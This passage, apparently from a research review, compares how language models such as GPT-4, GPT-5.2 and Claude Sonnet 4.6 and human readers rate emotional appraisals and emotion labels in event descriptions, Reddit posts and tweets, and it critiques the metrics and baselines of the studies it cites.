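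| Ratings | One rating | Average of five (estimate) | Majority vote of five (reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 1.57 | 1.26 | 0.99 (Ruder and colleagues); 1.46 (Troiano and colleagues) |
| GPT-4, original prompt | 1.45 | 1.40 | not tested |
| GPT-4, with confidence question | 1.61 | 1.56 | 1.12 |

The proceedings version of the paper by Ruder and colleagues has the same figures and does not explain the gain. The paper links to the crowd-enVENT data but not to any code for its analysis. Scoring the votes against something other than the event writers' own ratings, such as the readers' answers, might produce errors this small, but that is a guess. Until someone repeats the calculation, the single-rating results are safer to rely on. If the figure from Troiano and colleagues is right, one GPT-4 rating (1.45) was about as accurate as a majority vote of five readers (1.46), though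 probably less accurate than their average.

A master's thesis from the same university, *LLM afektiivsete tõlgendusdimensioonide hindajana* (Kõrge, 2025), offers a partial check. It used the same version of GPT-4 and adapted the same prompting code for 427 other descriptions. The writers, mostly college students in the San Francisco Bay Area, had described a recent event that caused them a strong negative emotion and rated it on ten statements from 1 to 9. Kõrge averaged five GPT-4 ratings per statement. The errors ranged from 1.88 to 3.25 points and averaged about 2.7, or 34% of the scale's range. On the scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4's error was 36% of the range for single ratings (1.45 points) and 28% for majority votes (1.12 points). The error of Kõrge's averages therefore looks closer to that of the single ratings, although the texts and statements were different.

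Kõrge also reports correlations with the authors' ratings, some of which are very low. GPT-4 did reasonably well at judging whether the author (0.62) or someone else (0.61) was responsible. On two statements about coping, "I can change this situation for the better" and "I can accept whatever happens in this situation", the correlation was 0.06. GPT-4's answers to these statements were fairly stable from run to run (0.56 and 0.67), even though they were almost unrelated to the authors' answers. Tak and Gratch had found a weakness on coping two years earlier. Coping is probably hard to judge because it depends on the person's resources as well as on the event.

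In Kõrge's results, GPT-4's error was smallest for the statement "this situation matters to me", at 1.88 points, but its ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the writers' own. Nearly everyone had described something that mattered a great deal to them, so GPT-4 could get a low error by giving every event a high rating.

### Asking for an emotion label as well

Appraisal theory suggests that appraisals should be easier to rate once the rater has worked out the emotion. A reader who decides that the author felt guilty, for example, has good reason to rate the author's responsibility highly. The human readers in crowd-enVENT chose an emotion before rating the appraisals, and Ruder and colleagues had GPT-4 do the same. GPT-4 chose the author's emotion about 55% of the time, and in 24 cases it gave an emotion that wasn't on the list, such as anxiety or betrayal.

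GPT-4's appraisal ratings were worse when it also named an emotion, with an error of 1.22 compared with 1.12 when it did not, using majority votes in both conditions. Ruder and colleagues suggest that naming the wrong emotion may have made the ratings less accurate. But the error was nearly as high when GPT-4 named the right emotion (1.21) as when it named the wrong one (1.24), so wrong guesses can explain only a little of the difference.

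Nearly all of the increase in error came from three statements about who or what caused the event. The error for the author's own responsibility more than doubled, from 1.03 to 2.26, and the errors for other people's responsibility and for chance each rose by about 0.4. Across the other 18 statements, the average error was almost the same with the emotion question (1.13) as without it (1.12).

Naming an emotion may have changed how GPT-4 assigned blame, but a mix-up in the data could also produce this pattern. Ruder and colleagues list the three statements in a different order from Troiano and colleagues. If the answers ended up in the wrong columns, GPT-4's ratings of chance, for example, would count as ratings of the author's responsibility. The paper doesn't include enough information to tell which explanation is right. For this reason, and because the figures are based on majority votes,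 they are weak evidence that asking for a label makes the ratings worse, and no evidence that it helps.

### Newer models on longer stories

In CAREBench, published in May 2026, Sun and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which appear to be the newest models with published scores against writers' own appraisals. They also tested four much smaller open models. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3.5 are general-purpose, while PsyLLM was trained further on artificial counselling conversations and EmoLLaMA on emotion-analysis data.

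The writers of 1,000 stories rated 22 statements about their own event, and five readers each rated 500 of the stories. The models had to imagine being the story's writer. They rated one statement at a time on a five-point scale from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree". In separate prompts, they picked every emotion that applied from ten positive and ten negative groups. The emotion scores in the table are F1 scores calculated for each story and then averaged.

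| Rater | Appraisal error (normalised RMSE) | Positive emotions (F1) | Negative emotions (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human reader | 0.389 | 0.615 | 0.564 |
| PsyLLM | 0.349 | 0.441 | 0.593 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.357 | 0.490 | 0.639 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.365 | 0.556 | 0.630 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.395 | 0.450 | 0.601 |
| Qwen 3.5 (9B) | 0.430 | 0.513 | 0.617 |
| EmoLLaMA (13B) | 0.443 | 0.224 | 0.532 |

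Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower appraisal error than a single reader on 20 of the 22 statements. It did worse on whether the situation related to the person's goals and on whether the person could choose to leave it. The comparison is not exact because the readers' figures come from the 500 stories they read, while the models apparently rated all 1,000.

Claude's average error was about 8% below a single reader's, the same margin as GPT-4's on crowd-enVENT. The margin had not grown despite almost three years of progress in language models. This comparison is rough because the texts and statements differ between the corpora, and nobody seems to have run the older and newer models on the same one. GPT-4 may already have been close to the best accuracy the texts allow. A better model can't recover an evaluation that the author left out, or correct for a particular author's habit of avoiding the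 ends of the scale.

These scores also compare the models with individual readers. Sun and colleagues do not report the error of the five readers' average, which would probably be a good deal lower. If averaging helped as much as it seems to in crowd-enVENT, where it cuts the estimated error by about a fifth, the average's error would be around 0.31, lower than any model's.

### Which appraisals and emotions the newer models get wrong

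The 22 statements in CAREBench belong to five broad dimensions. Sun and colleagues say the models had the most difficulty with accountability, control and certainty. Averaging the published errors within each dimension gives a slightly different result for the two strongest general-purpose models.

| Dimension | One reader | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congruence (is it good or bad for me?) | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
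| Relevance (does it matter to me?) | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Accountability (who is responsible?) | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Certainty (do I know what is happening and what comes next?) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Control (can I change or leave it?) | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Control was the hardest dimension for Claude and almost the hardest for GPT-5.2. Accountability was also hard for GPT-5.2, which did worse than the readers at judging whether someone else was responsible and whether anyone had caused the situation intentionally. Claude did about as well on accountability as on relevance. The smaller models had much larger errors on some of these statements and account for much of the overall pattern.

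Sun and colleagues compare this ranking with child development, since children understand relevance and congruence before they understand control and accountability. They suggest that models may lack the abilities that children acquire later. But the adult readers, who presumably had those abilities, found the dimensions hard in the same order. A simpler explanation is that stories tend to make clear whether an event was good or bad but give less information about what the person could have done.

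When Sun and colleagues scored each story separately, the models were better than readers at recognizing negative emotions and worse at recognizing positive ones. The weakness on positive emotions largely disappears when they pool the labels from all the stories before calculating F1. On that measure, Claude scored 0.535, the readers 0.525 and GPT-5.2 0.517. When an author reported feeling hopeful, readers noticed it 60% of the time, Claude 43% and GPT-5.2 32%. The models also tended to miss inspiration and disgust, but they noticed when the author felt glad about 85% of the time, compared with 68% for readers.

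All six models came closer than a single reader did to the writers' own ratings of how strong their positive and negative feelings were. In 2023, Tak and Gratch had found that estimating the strength of emotions was one of the weaknesses of GPT models.

### Does it help to write out the reasoning first?

Before rating the statements, the people who wrote CAREBench's stories explained their appraisals by answering five open questions, such as "Did you feel like you were in control? Why?" Readers and models answered the same questions on the writer's behalf. Two evaluators then compared these answers with the writer's own for 100 stories. They judged 57% of Claude's and GPT-5.2's answers consistent with the writer's, compared with 45% of the readers'. When they had to pick the single best answer, they chose the human reader's slightly more often than Claude's (15.2% vs. 14.9%).

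Sun and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of people on appraisal reasoning, but the evidence is weak. People's lead in best answers is tiny, and the two evaluators hardly agreed about which answers were best (kappa 0.10). The other evidence comes from automatic scores for similarity to the author's wording, which favour people because readers, like authors, wrote short answers. EmoLLaMA got the highest similarity scores of all the models despite having the largest error on the appraisal ratings.

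One person in CAREBench wrote about the death of a friend's 96-year-old mother and said that the situation had neither helped nor hurt.

The human reader wrote that it hurt because someone they knew had died. Claude wrote that it hadn't really hurt, which was closer to the author's own account. Claude did worse on a story about a lost basketball game. The author said only that they had no control because they were watching from home, and the human reader said much the same. Claude added that the fan felt "completely powerless and frustrated".

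Sun and colleagues next tested whether such explanations improve a model's ratings. Adding the author's own explanation to the story reduced the appraisal error of every model, by 0.019 for Claude, 0.022 for GPT-5.2 and 0.052 for Llama. In tests on the four open models, explanations about accountability, control and certainty helped most with the matching statements. The gains were surprisingly small, since an author who writes "I didn't feel like I was in control" has nearly answered one of the statements. Claude's error was still about 0.34. Much of the remaining error probably comes from details that the five answers don't cover and from differences in how people use the scale.

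Giving the models their own explanations mostly made them less accurate. Appraisal error rose by between 0.011 and 0.022 for Claude, GPT-5.2, Qwen and PsyLLM, and hardly changed for EmoLLaMA. Only Llama improved, with its error falling by 0.033. All six models became worse at identifying negative emotions. GPT-5.2's F1 fell the most, from 0.630 to about 0.527. Sun and colleagues noticed that the models often used exaggerated emotional language in their explanations, as Claude did about the basketball game. A model that reads this language as part of the story may rate the event as more upsetting than it was.

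These explanations were short, at around 60 tokens per question. Sun and colleagues also switched off the "thinking" mode, in which some models reason at length before answering, after a pilot study found no significant benefit. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about models that work through a story in detail.

The explanations also help to interpret the result for PsyLLM, a small model that had the lowest appraisal error of all, ahead of Claude and GPT-5.2. Sun and colleagues took cases where the author and a reader had given ratings on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. They replaced the author's explanation with the reader's and checked whether the model's rating moved in the same direction as the human ratings. It usually did for Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen. PsyLLM responded more weakly to the change, and it had also gained almost nothing (0.002) from the authors' explanations.

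PsyLLM's low error may therefore come more from giving moderate ratings than from reading the descriptions closely. Moderate ratings can keep RMSE low even when a model barely distinguishes one person's situation from another's. Correlations with the writers' ratings would show whether this is true of PsyLLM, but Sun and colleagues report only the size of the errors.

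## How well do models rate appraisals in Reddit posts?

Researchers seem to have compared models' appraisals of Reddit posts only with those of other readers, and most of the models they tested are old. In the main study, from 2023, ChatGPT's ratings were about as close to a trained annotator's as a second annotator's were, but ChatGPT was worse at telling which posts deserved higher ratings.

### Two annotators and one difficult question

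Zhan and colleagues trained two annotators for CovidET-Appraisals, and both rated the same 40 of its 241 COVID-19 posts. Most of the paper's analyses exclude the three questions whose answers were mostly "not mentioned". On the other 21 questions, the two annotators' ratings differed by an average of 1.73 points. Their average rank correlation, which measures how similarly two people order the posts, was 0.50.

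Agreement between raters, measured by alpha, was 0.65, which is high for this kind of work. But alpha seems to have been calculated across all 21 questions together, which makes a high value easier to reach. Two people who rated every pandemic post as challenging and unpleasant would agree well across questions even if they couldn't distinguish between the posts.

One post shows how much a reader has to infer. The writer has heard that vaccinated people who get only mildly ill can still get long COVID, and that people on another forum expect a huge problem because no vaccine prevents it. The writer had just begun to feel free and now wants to stay indoors for good. The annotator had to rate how far the writer thought circumstances beyond anyone's control were responsible for the situation.

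The post doesn't name a cause. A reader must decide what "the situation" is, notice that the writer mentions vaccinated people without blaming them, and conclude that nobody can control a disease that vaccines don't prevent. The annotator reasoned this way and gave a rating of 9, although the paper's appendix lists it as 8. This reading is sensible, but the writer might have privately blamed a government for lifting restrictions too soon.

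ChatGPT gave a 7, and its explanation cited the writer's helplessness. Alpaca 7B, a small open model, gave a 5, and its explanation cited luck and the weather, which were examples in the question and irrelevant to the post. Dolly 12B, another open model, also gave a 7, but its explanation relied on a claim about natural immunity that the writer never made. A model can therefore give a rating close to the human one without understanding the post.

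### How close the models' ratings were

Zhan and colleagues tested five open models and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave the models instructions but no examples, and averaged the results of five runs. The table shows the average gap between the model and human ratings, not the RMSE.

| Rater | Average gap (scale of 1 to 9) | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Second annotator (40 posts) | 1.73 | 0.50 |
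| ChatGPT | 1.69 | 0.39 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.35 | 0.08 |
| Dolly 12B | 2.75 | 0.02 |
| Dolly 7B | 2.81 | −0.01 |
| FLAN-T5 (11B) | 3.27 | 0.23 |
| Alpaca 13B | 3.87 | −0.04 |

Alpaca 7B had the second-smallest gap of the models, even though its ratings were almost uncorrelated with the annotators'. On some questions it gave every post the same rating. FLAN-T5 had a much larger gap but was better at ordering the posts. ChatGPT did best of the models on both measures. Its gap was slightly smaller than the second annotator's, but its correlation was lower, and the difference in correlation is probably more informative.

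ChatGPT also usually recognised when a post didn't mention something (F1 0.92). Alpaca 7B had the same score, so this part of the task was probably easy.

Zhan and colleagues show the results for individual questions only in charts, which rank the 21 questions by correlation. In the table below, rank 1 is the question with the best agreement.

| What the question is about | Annotator with annotator | ChatGPT with annotators |
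|---|---|---|
| Coping emotionally | 1 | 2 |
| Coping with the problem | 2 | 1 |
| Own responsibility | 3 | 14 |
| Control by circumstances | 4 | 16 |
| Pleasantness | 5 | 5 |
| Other people's responsibility | 8 | 7 |
| Responsibility of circumstances | 12 | 17 |
| Certainty | 13 | 13 |
| Loss | 19 | 12 |
| Whether the writer expected it | 20 | 21 |
| Relevance to the writer's goals | 21 | 15 |

People who post on a support forum often write about how they are coping, which may be why the questions about coping rank highest. The low rank for ChatGPT on the writer's own responsibility is harder to explain, since the annotators agreed well on it.

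### How people judged the explanations

The annotators and the models also had to explain each rating. Zhan and colleagues had crowd workers judge these explanations without knowing who or what had written them. Two workers scored each explanation, and the researchers converted their answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the explanation | True to the post | Relevant | Justifies the rating | Useful |
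|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| FLAN-T5 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

ChatGPT's explanations were twice as long as the annotators' (58 tokens against 29), and Zhan and colleagues think this helped. In one post, a student with migraines and a sensory disability asks where to find comfortable masks, because it looks as if everyone will have to wear them at school. Asked whether the student thought other people controlled the situation, the annotator and ChatGPT both answered 1 and wrote that the post didn't suggest this. ChatGPT added that the student was looking for suitable masks, which was accurate but didn't support the rating. The judges gave the annotator's explanation 0.25 for being true to the post, since the school was apparently setting the rules, but gave ChatGPT's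 0.75.

The comparison also covers only cases where ChatGPT, Alpaca 7B and FLAN-T5 all came within a point of a human rating, which left 65 explanations from each model. It shows that ChatGPT could write a good explanation for a rating close to a person's, but not how convincing its explanations were when its rating was wrong.

### Why these scores aren't comparable with those for event descriptions

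ChatGPT's average gap on Reddit was 21% of the scale, while Ruder and colleagues found an error of 36% for GPT-4 on short event descriptions. These figures are not directly comparable, so they don't show that ChatGPT, the older model, did better or that Reddit posts are easier. The GPT-4 figure is an RMSE, which is never smaller than the average gap for the same ratings. More importantly, GPT-4's ratings were compared with those of the people who lived through the events, while ChatGPT's were compared with those of someone who had read the same post.

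Models usually match a reader's ratings more easily than the author's. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (2024) compared GPT-4's ratings with those of the texts' authors and readers, and found that GPT-4 agreed more with the average reader than with the author on 20 of 21 appraisals.

The results for coping suggest that comparing a model's ratings with annotators' could be misleading. ChatGPT did best on coping when rating Reddit posts, but Kõrge found that GPT-4's ratings of two coping statements were almost unrelated to those of the people who wrote the texts. The two studies used different statements and texts, and the Reddit writers may have said more about coping. But ChatGPT and the annotators may also have made the same wrong assumptions about the Reddit writers. Hofmann and colleagues recommended in 2021 that appraisal ratings ideally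 come from the person who had the experience, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that theirs do not.

### Moving a classifier from event descriptions to Reddit

CovidET-Appraisals covers a single topic, whereas *APPReddit* (Stranisci, Frenda and colleagues, 2022) uses 500 posts from 20 forums, including ones for relationship advice, anxiety and confessions. The posts are divided into 1,091 events because appraisals can change within a post. In one post, the writer learns that a boy they used to babysit has died, then wonders whether they could have prevented it. Annotators rated the writer's control over the death as low and held someone else responsible. For the self-reproach, they rated the writer's control as high and held the writer responsible.

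Two annotators from a pool of five rated each event on five appraisals. Agreement (alpha) was 0.36 for unexpectedness, 0.38 for control, 0.41 for responsibility, 0.44 for certainty and 0.48 for whether the event suited the writer's goals. Some disagreements arose because annotators were rating different events. For example, when a writer asked strangers to make them feel better, some annotators rated the request and others rated the improvement the writer hoped for.

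Stranisci and colleagues then tested whether a classifier trained on elicited descriptions would work on Reddit posts. They trained it on the 1,001 texts from *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text*. Readers had labeled both those texts and the Reddit posts. The classifier was a support vector machine, a simple program that here used only the words in a text and ignored their order. It classified each appraisal as high or low.

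Because some answers are much more common than others, the last column of the table estimates the score for giving the same answer every time. The estimate uses whichever answer is more common in the elicited descriptions. If that answer is right for a share p of the Reddit events, and the F1 scores for "high" and "low" count in proportion to their frequency, then:

F1 = 2p² ÷ ( 1 + p )

| Appraisal of Reddit events | Trained on Reddit | Trained on event descriptions | Same answer every time (estimate) |
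|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Suits the writer's goals | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Writer's responsibility | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Writer's control | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Stranisci and colleagues don't say which kind of F1 they used, but the close match suggests it was this one. If so, the classifier trained on event descriptions learned almost nothing that helped it rate Reddit posts. It scored high on certainty only because the writers in both collections were certain about most events. Even the classifier trained on Reddit did no better on certainty than always giving the same answer, and only slightly better on control.

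Training on Reddit and testing on the elicited descriptions worked better than the reverse. The classifier trained on Reddit scored 0.84 on whether elicited events were pleasant, as high as one trained on the descriptions and above the 0.78 expected from a fixed answer. On responsibility it scored 0.55, compared with 0.62 for the classifier trained on descriptions and 0.47 for the best fixed answer. Reddit may have been the better training material because its answers were more evenly balanced. About 85% of the elicited events were unpleasant, so a classifier could do well on them by nearly always predicting "unpleasant".

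Training on both collections removed most of the loss. On Reddit, the score for responsibility rose from 0.32 to 0.69, the same as with Reddit training alone. This suggests that classifying Reddit posts requires training on some labelled Reddit posts, and that adding event descriptions does little harm. But the experiment can't separate the effect of differences in the writing from that of differences in the labels. The two teams used different theories and rating scales, and Stranisci and colleagues had to treat "suits the writer's goals" as equivalent to "pleasant".

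### Newer models on Reddit

*Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* (2025) appears to contain the only 2025 or 2026 test of newer models on these corpora. It used the 40 CovidET-Appraisals posts that both annotators had rated, and tested the same models on crowd-enVENT. It matched 16 of the Reddit questions to those in crowd-enVENT and adjusted the ratings to fit. The table shows the average gap between each model's mean rating and the readers' mean.

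| Rater | Event descriptions | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 1.28 | 0.92 |
| DeBERTa, trained on event descriptions | 0.67 | 1.02 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The larger Qwen model's gap was about the same on both kinds of text, but it was 33% smaller than the baseline's on event descriptions and only 6% smaller on Reddit. All 40 Reddit posts came from one forum about one disease, so a rater could do fairly well without distinguishing between them. DeBERTa, a small model trained on thousands of elicited descriptions, was the best on that kind of text but worse than the baseline on Reddit. APPReddit found the same pattern with a less capable classifier.

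There appear to be no published scores on either Reddit corpus for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Sun and colleagues tested on elicited stories. These models might do much better than GPT-3.5 or Qwen2.5.

### Posts that their own authors rated

Researchers now have writers' own appraisals of the events they posted about on other social media. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) asked 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland for posts they had written about an emotional event, each with text and an image. Most of the posts came from Facebook, Instagram and X. The people who wrote them rated each event on the 21 appraisals from crowd-enVENT, and three readers each guessed the ratings for 1,440 of the 7,200 posts.

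The researchers tested Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, without giving it examples. They also trained CLIP, an older model for images and text, on the authors' ratings. Both models saw only the text. The figures are RMSEs on the scale from 1 to 5.

| Rater | All 21 appraisals | Pleasantness | Own responsibility | Important consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 1.70 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.72 |
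| Average of three readers | 1.46 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.46 |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.71 | 1.48 | 1.45 | 2.21 |
| CLIP, trained on authors' ratings | 1.38 | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| Average rating every time | 1.46 | 1.68 | 1.32 | 1.42 |

Qwen was about as accurate as a single reader, but both did worse overall than a baseline that gave every post the average rating. Qwen beat the baseline only on pleasantness and unpleasantness. Adding the image made Qwen's average slightly worse (1.75).

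A fixed answer is hard to beat on RMSE. A rater whose ratings have the same average and spread as the authors' ratings does better only if the two sets of ratings correlate above 0.5. Qwen and the readers may therefore have recognised some differences between posts that are not reflected in these scores.

Individual readers also did worse here than in crowd-enVENT, where their error on the same 21 appraisals was 1.57. This comparison is fairer than any with the Reddit corpora because the authors' own ratings were the benchmark in both cases, although the authors and events differed.

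Bagdon and colleagues also trained CLIP on either the original post or a description of the same event that the poster wrote for the study. Using the description lowered the error on pleasantness by 0.16 but the average error by only 0.04. Missing facts about the event therefore seem to explain little of the error on most appraisals. The researchers suggest that even in the descriptions, posters report what happened but not how they saw it.

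### Good emotion labels don't guarantee good appraisals

On the same social media posts, Qwen was nearly as good as the trained CLIP model at choosing the author's emotion from the text (macro-F1 0.47 against 0.50), but much worse at rating appraisals (error of 1.71 against 1.38).

Human appraisal ratings also predicted emotion labels poorly in CovidET-Appraisals. When Zhan and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict each post's emotions from these ratings alone, F1 averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.06 for trust to 0.40 for fear. The test set had only about 48 posts, so a larger study might find a stronger link. For now, researchers who need appraisals of social media posts can't rely on a model's emotion-label score to tell them how well it rates appraisals. Pleasantness is the only appraisal so far with reasonable support from both readers' and authors' ratings.

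## Does the same model agree less with human labels on tweets and Reddit comments than on survey reports?

Researchers have compared models' emotion labels with people's on many more kinds of text than they have for appraisals. In a 2024 comparison, GPT-4 scored about half as high on Reddit comments as on survey reports. Much of that difference seems to come from the longer list of labels used for the Reddit comments and the way people had labelled them. Studies that keep the labels the same don't find that informal writing is always harder for models.

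### GPT-4 on four corpora

In *From Text to Emotion*, Niu, Jaiswal and Mower Provost (2024) took 500 texts from each of four corpora: ISEAR's survey reports, the SemEval-2018 tweets, the Reddit comments in GoEmotions and the mixed sentences in EmoBank. For the first three, they gave GPT-4 the text, a list of emotions and instructions much like those given to the GoEmotions raters, but no examples. They also trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on each corpus's labels.

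| | Survey reports (ISEAR) | Tweets (SemEval-2018) | Reddit comments (GoEmotions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (macro-F1) | 0.739 | 0.511 | 0.375 |
| BERT trained on the corpus (macro-F1) | 0.726 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| Labels on the list | 7 | 11 | 28, including neutral |
| Labels per text | One | Any number | One or more |
| Source of the labels | The writer | Readers | Readers |
| Sample | Random | Favours rare emotions | Favours rare emotions |

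The lower rows show how much else changes along with the kind of writing. The number of labels alone makes the Reddit score less stable. If each comment had one label, 500 comments across 28 labels would average fewer than 20 per label, so a few errors could change a label's F1 a lot.

BERT's scores give some idea of how hard each task was. From survey reports to tweets, BERT's score fell by 0.18 and GPT-4's by 0.23, so whatever made the tweets harder also affected a model trained on thousands of human-labeled examples. From tweets to Reddit comments, BERT's score fell by only 0.03, while GPT-4's fell by 0.14. BERT was trained on more than 40,000 Reddit comments, several times the number of tweets, and may have learned habits of the raters that nobody had explained to GPT-4.

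Niu and colleagues also report recall, the share of the recorded labels that a model finds, averaged over the categories. GPT-4's recall was 0.747 on survey reports, 0.476 on tweets and 0.485 on Reddit comments. Since its recall was about the same on Reddit comments as on tweets, its lower F1 on Reddit must come mainly from adding labels that were not recorded. Some of these were probably mistakes, but others may be emotions that Demszky and colleagues filtered out because only one rater noticed them.

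GPT-4 also had trouble with some of the survey reports. It matched the writer's label on 94% of the reports about joy, fear and sadness, but on only 59% of those about anger and 44% of those about shame. It most often mistook anger for sadness, and shame for guilt. Niu and colleagues report that it mistook guilt for shame, but the axes of their chart appear to be swapped, because the recall they report fits the chart only if the writers' labels are on the axis marked as GPT-4's.

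EmoBank has ratings instead of labels, so its result can't be ranked with the others. GPT-4's pleasantness ratings correlated at 0.764 with the readers' average, compared with 0.321 for BERT, but GPT-4's average error was larger (0.65 points against 0.44). GPT-4 answered in whole numbers, and its ratings were spread about twice as widely as the human averages. The correlation was probably higher because Niu and colleagues favoured sentences far from neutral, which are easier to put in order.

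### Did the human labels lower GPT-4's score?

Niu and colleagues then looked at texts for which GPT-4's labels and the recorded human labels did not overlap. Two of four University of Michigan students judged each text, choosing the answer that better described the emotion without knowing the source of either. They preferred GPT-4's answer on 62.3% of the survey reports, 68.2% of the tweets and 71.1% of the Reddit comments. Niu and colleagues conclude that scores based on aggregated human labels can underestimate GPT-4.

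The published counts allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. The table shows how often GPT-4 would be "right" under three rules.

| Rule for counting GPT-4 as right | Survey reports | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| It shares a label with the human record | 74% | 43% |
| It shares a label, or the students preferred its answer | 90% | 84% |
| It shares a label, or wins a coin toss | 87% | 72% |

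Including the students' choices shrinks the gap between survey reports and Reddit from 31 points to about 7. However, the students had to choose either GPT-4's label or the human one, so even random choices would have favored GPT-4 in about half the disagreements. Because there were far more disagreements on Reddit, that alone would have cut the gap to 15 points. The students' preferences therefore suggest that the human labels are part of the reason for GPT-4's low Reddit score, but that they explain less of the gap than the second row implies.

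The students also often disagreed with each other. Two students judged each Reddit comment, and they disagreed on about a third of the comments (95 of 283). If each had picked GPT-4's label 71% of the time regardless of the comment, they would have disagreed on 41%. Their choices are better evidence of a general preference for GPT-4's labels than of which label was right for a particular comment.

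For the survey reports, writers labeled their own emotions. When the students preferred GPT-4's answer in 62% of its disagreements with those labels, they may have been choosing what the text suggests to a reader over what the writer felt. The students' judgments are more useful for tweets and Reddit comments, because readers also provided the original labels for those texts.

Niu, Mower Provost and other colleagues repeated the comparison with 59 American crowdworkers in *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*. This time they included every text on which the two answers differed at all. The crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's labels on 60.7% of survey reports, 58.2% of tweets and 66.4% of Reddit comments. The study again found an overall preference for GPT-4's labels, but not a steady rise from survey reports to tweets to Reddit comments. Even among texts whose emotion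 all three judges felt confident about, they agreed unanimously on only 40.5%, compared with 25% expected by chance.

GPT-4 had less of an advantage on EmoBank. When it ranked two sentences by pleasantness in the opposite order from the human ratings, the students preferred GPT-4's ranking 56% of the time.

Niu and colleagues also trained one copy of BERT on the human labels for GoEmotions and another on GPT-4's labels for the same comments. Each did better when tested on the kind of label it had learned from, so the researchers made a test set of 405 comments that they considered more reliable. On that set, the copy trained on GPT-4's labels scored 0.524 and the copy trained on human labels scored 0.392.

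This result is close to circular and adds little to what the students' preferences already showed. For 188 of the 405 comments, the correct answer was whichever label both students preferred, which I estimate was GPT-4's in about 150 cases. For the other 217, where the two labels overlapped, the researchers picked one at random. GPT-4 therefore supplied roughly two thirds of the correct answers, which favored the model trained on its labels.

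### Using the same labels for different kinds of text

*Rethinking Emotion Annotations* has the clearest evidence on how a longer list of emotions affects agreement, though it comes from people rather than models. Separate groups labelled the same Reddit comments from a list of 11 emotions or a list of 30. The researchers measured agreement as the number of labels two people shared divided by the number that either had chosen. It averaged 0.29 with the short list and 0.20 with the long one, so the longer list alone reduced agreement by almost a third.

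The short list also restricted people more: they said they would have used other words for 33.5% of the comments with the short list and 11.6% with the long one. It limited GPT-4 in the same way. When Niu and colleagues let GPT-4 describe the emotion freely, the students preferred its description to its choice from the list on 73.8% of tweets but only 55.2% of Reddit comments, where the list was long. A high score on ISEAR may therefore mean that GPT-4 chose the expected word from seven rough options, which is easier than describing the emotion well.

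Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, used the same four labels across ten social media datasets, keeping only texts with exactly one of joy, sadness, anger or fear. They tested several systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna without examples and with its reasoning mode off. The table compares GPT-6 Luna on five of the datasets with a small multilingual model that they trained on each dataset in turn.

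| Dataset | GPT-6 Luna (macro-F1) | Small model trained on the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| German Reddit posts (BRIGHTER) | 0.854 | 0.712 |
| English tweets (EmoEvent) | 0.789 | 0.764 |
| English tweets (SemEval-2018) | 0.784 | 0.797 |
| Italian online comments (MultiEmotions-It) | 0.589 | 0.575 |
| English Reddit comments (GoEmotions) | 0.563 | 0.778 |

GPT-6 Luna still did much worse on GoEmotions than on English tweets, so the number of labels can't be the only reason for the gap. The use of Reddit comments can't be the only reason either, because GPT-6 Luna's best score in the study was on German Reddit posts. The small model did about as well on GoEmotions as on tweets, so the comments contain enough information to predict the labels for someone who knows how the raters used them.

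Piccolo and colleagues attribute many of the errors to the joy label, which in their version of GoEmotions combines about a dozen positive categories, such as gratitude and approval. Jev, a commercial system that scored about as well as GPT-6 Luna overall, labelled 306 of the 2,034 "joy" comments as anger and 169 as sadness. The small model made these errors 126 and 40 times, respectively. A comment that approves of someone's angry rant might count as joy under this scheme but sound angry to anyone who hadn't seen the raters' instructions. Piccolo and colleagues say their data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

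Macro-F1 makes these errors look worse. GPT-6 Luna's F1 for joy was still above 0.8, so its average for the other three emotions must have been about 0.48. Joy accounts for two thirds of the test comments, so misreading even a modest share of them as anger greatly lowers the score for anger. The share of each emotion can distort a comparison between datasets even when the labels are the same. Of the study's two sets of Facebook posts, one had only one test text that expressed fear and the other had two, so a single answer could decide a quarter of the score.

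The study has no survey reports, so it can't answer the original question. *The BamNLP Emotion Hub* (2026) covers a wider range, with 48 emotion corpora, but its main comparison uses models trained on one corpus and tested on another. These models typically reached 65% of the score of a model trained on the test corpus when the kind of text stayed the same, and 53% when it changed. Changing the kind of text lowered scores, but most of the loss occurred without that change, probably because each corpus has its own topics, labels and raters. The same project found that prompted language models matched trained ones on the basic emotions but not on others, which also suggests that the choice of labels matters.

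### Sentiment and pleasantness across genres

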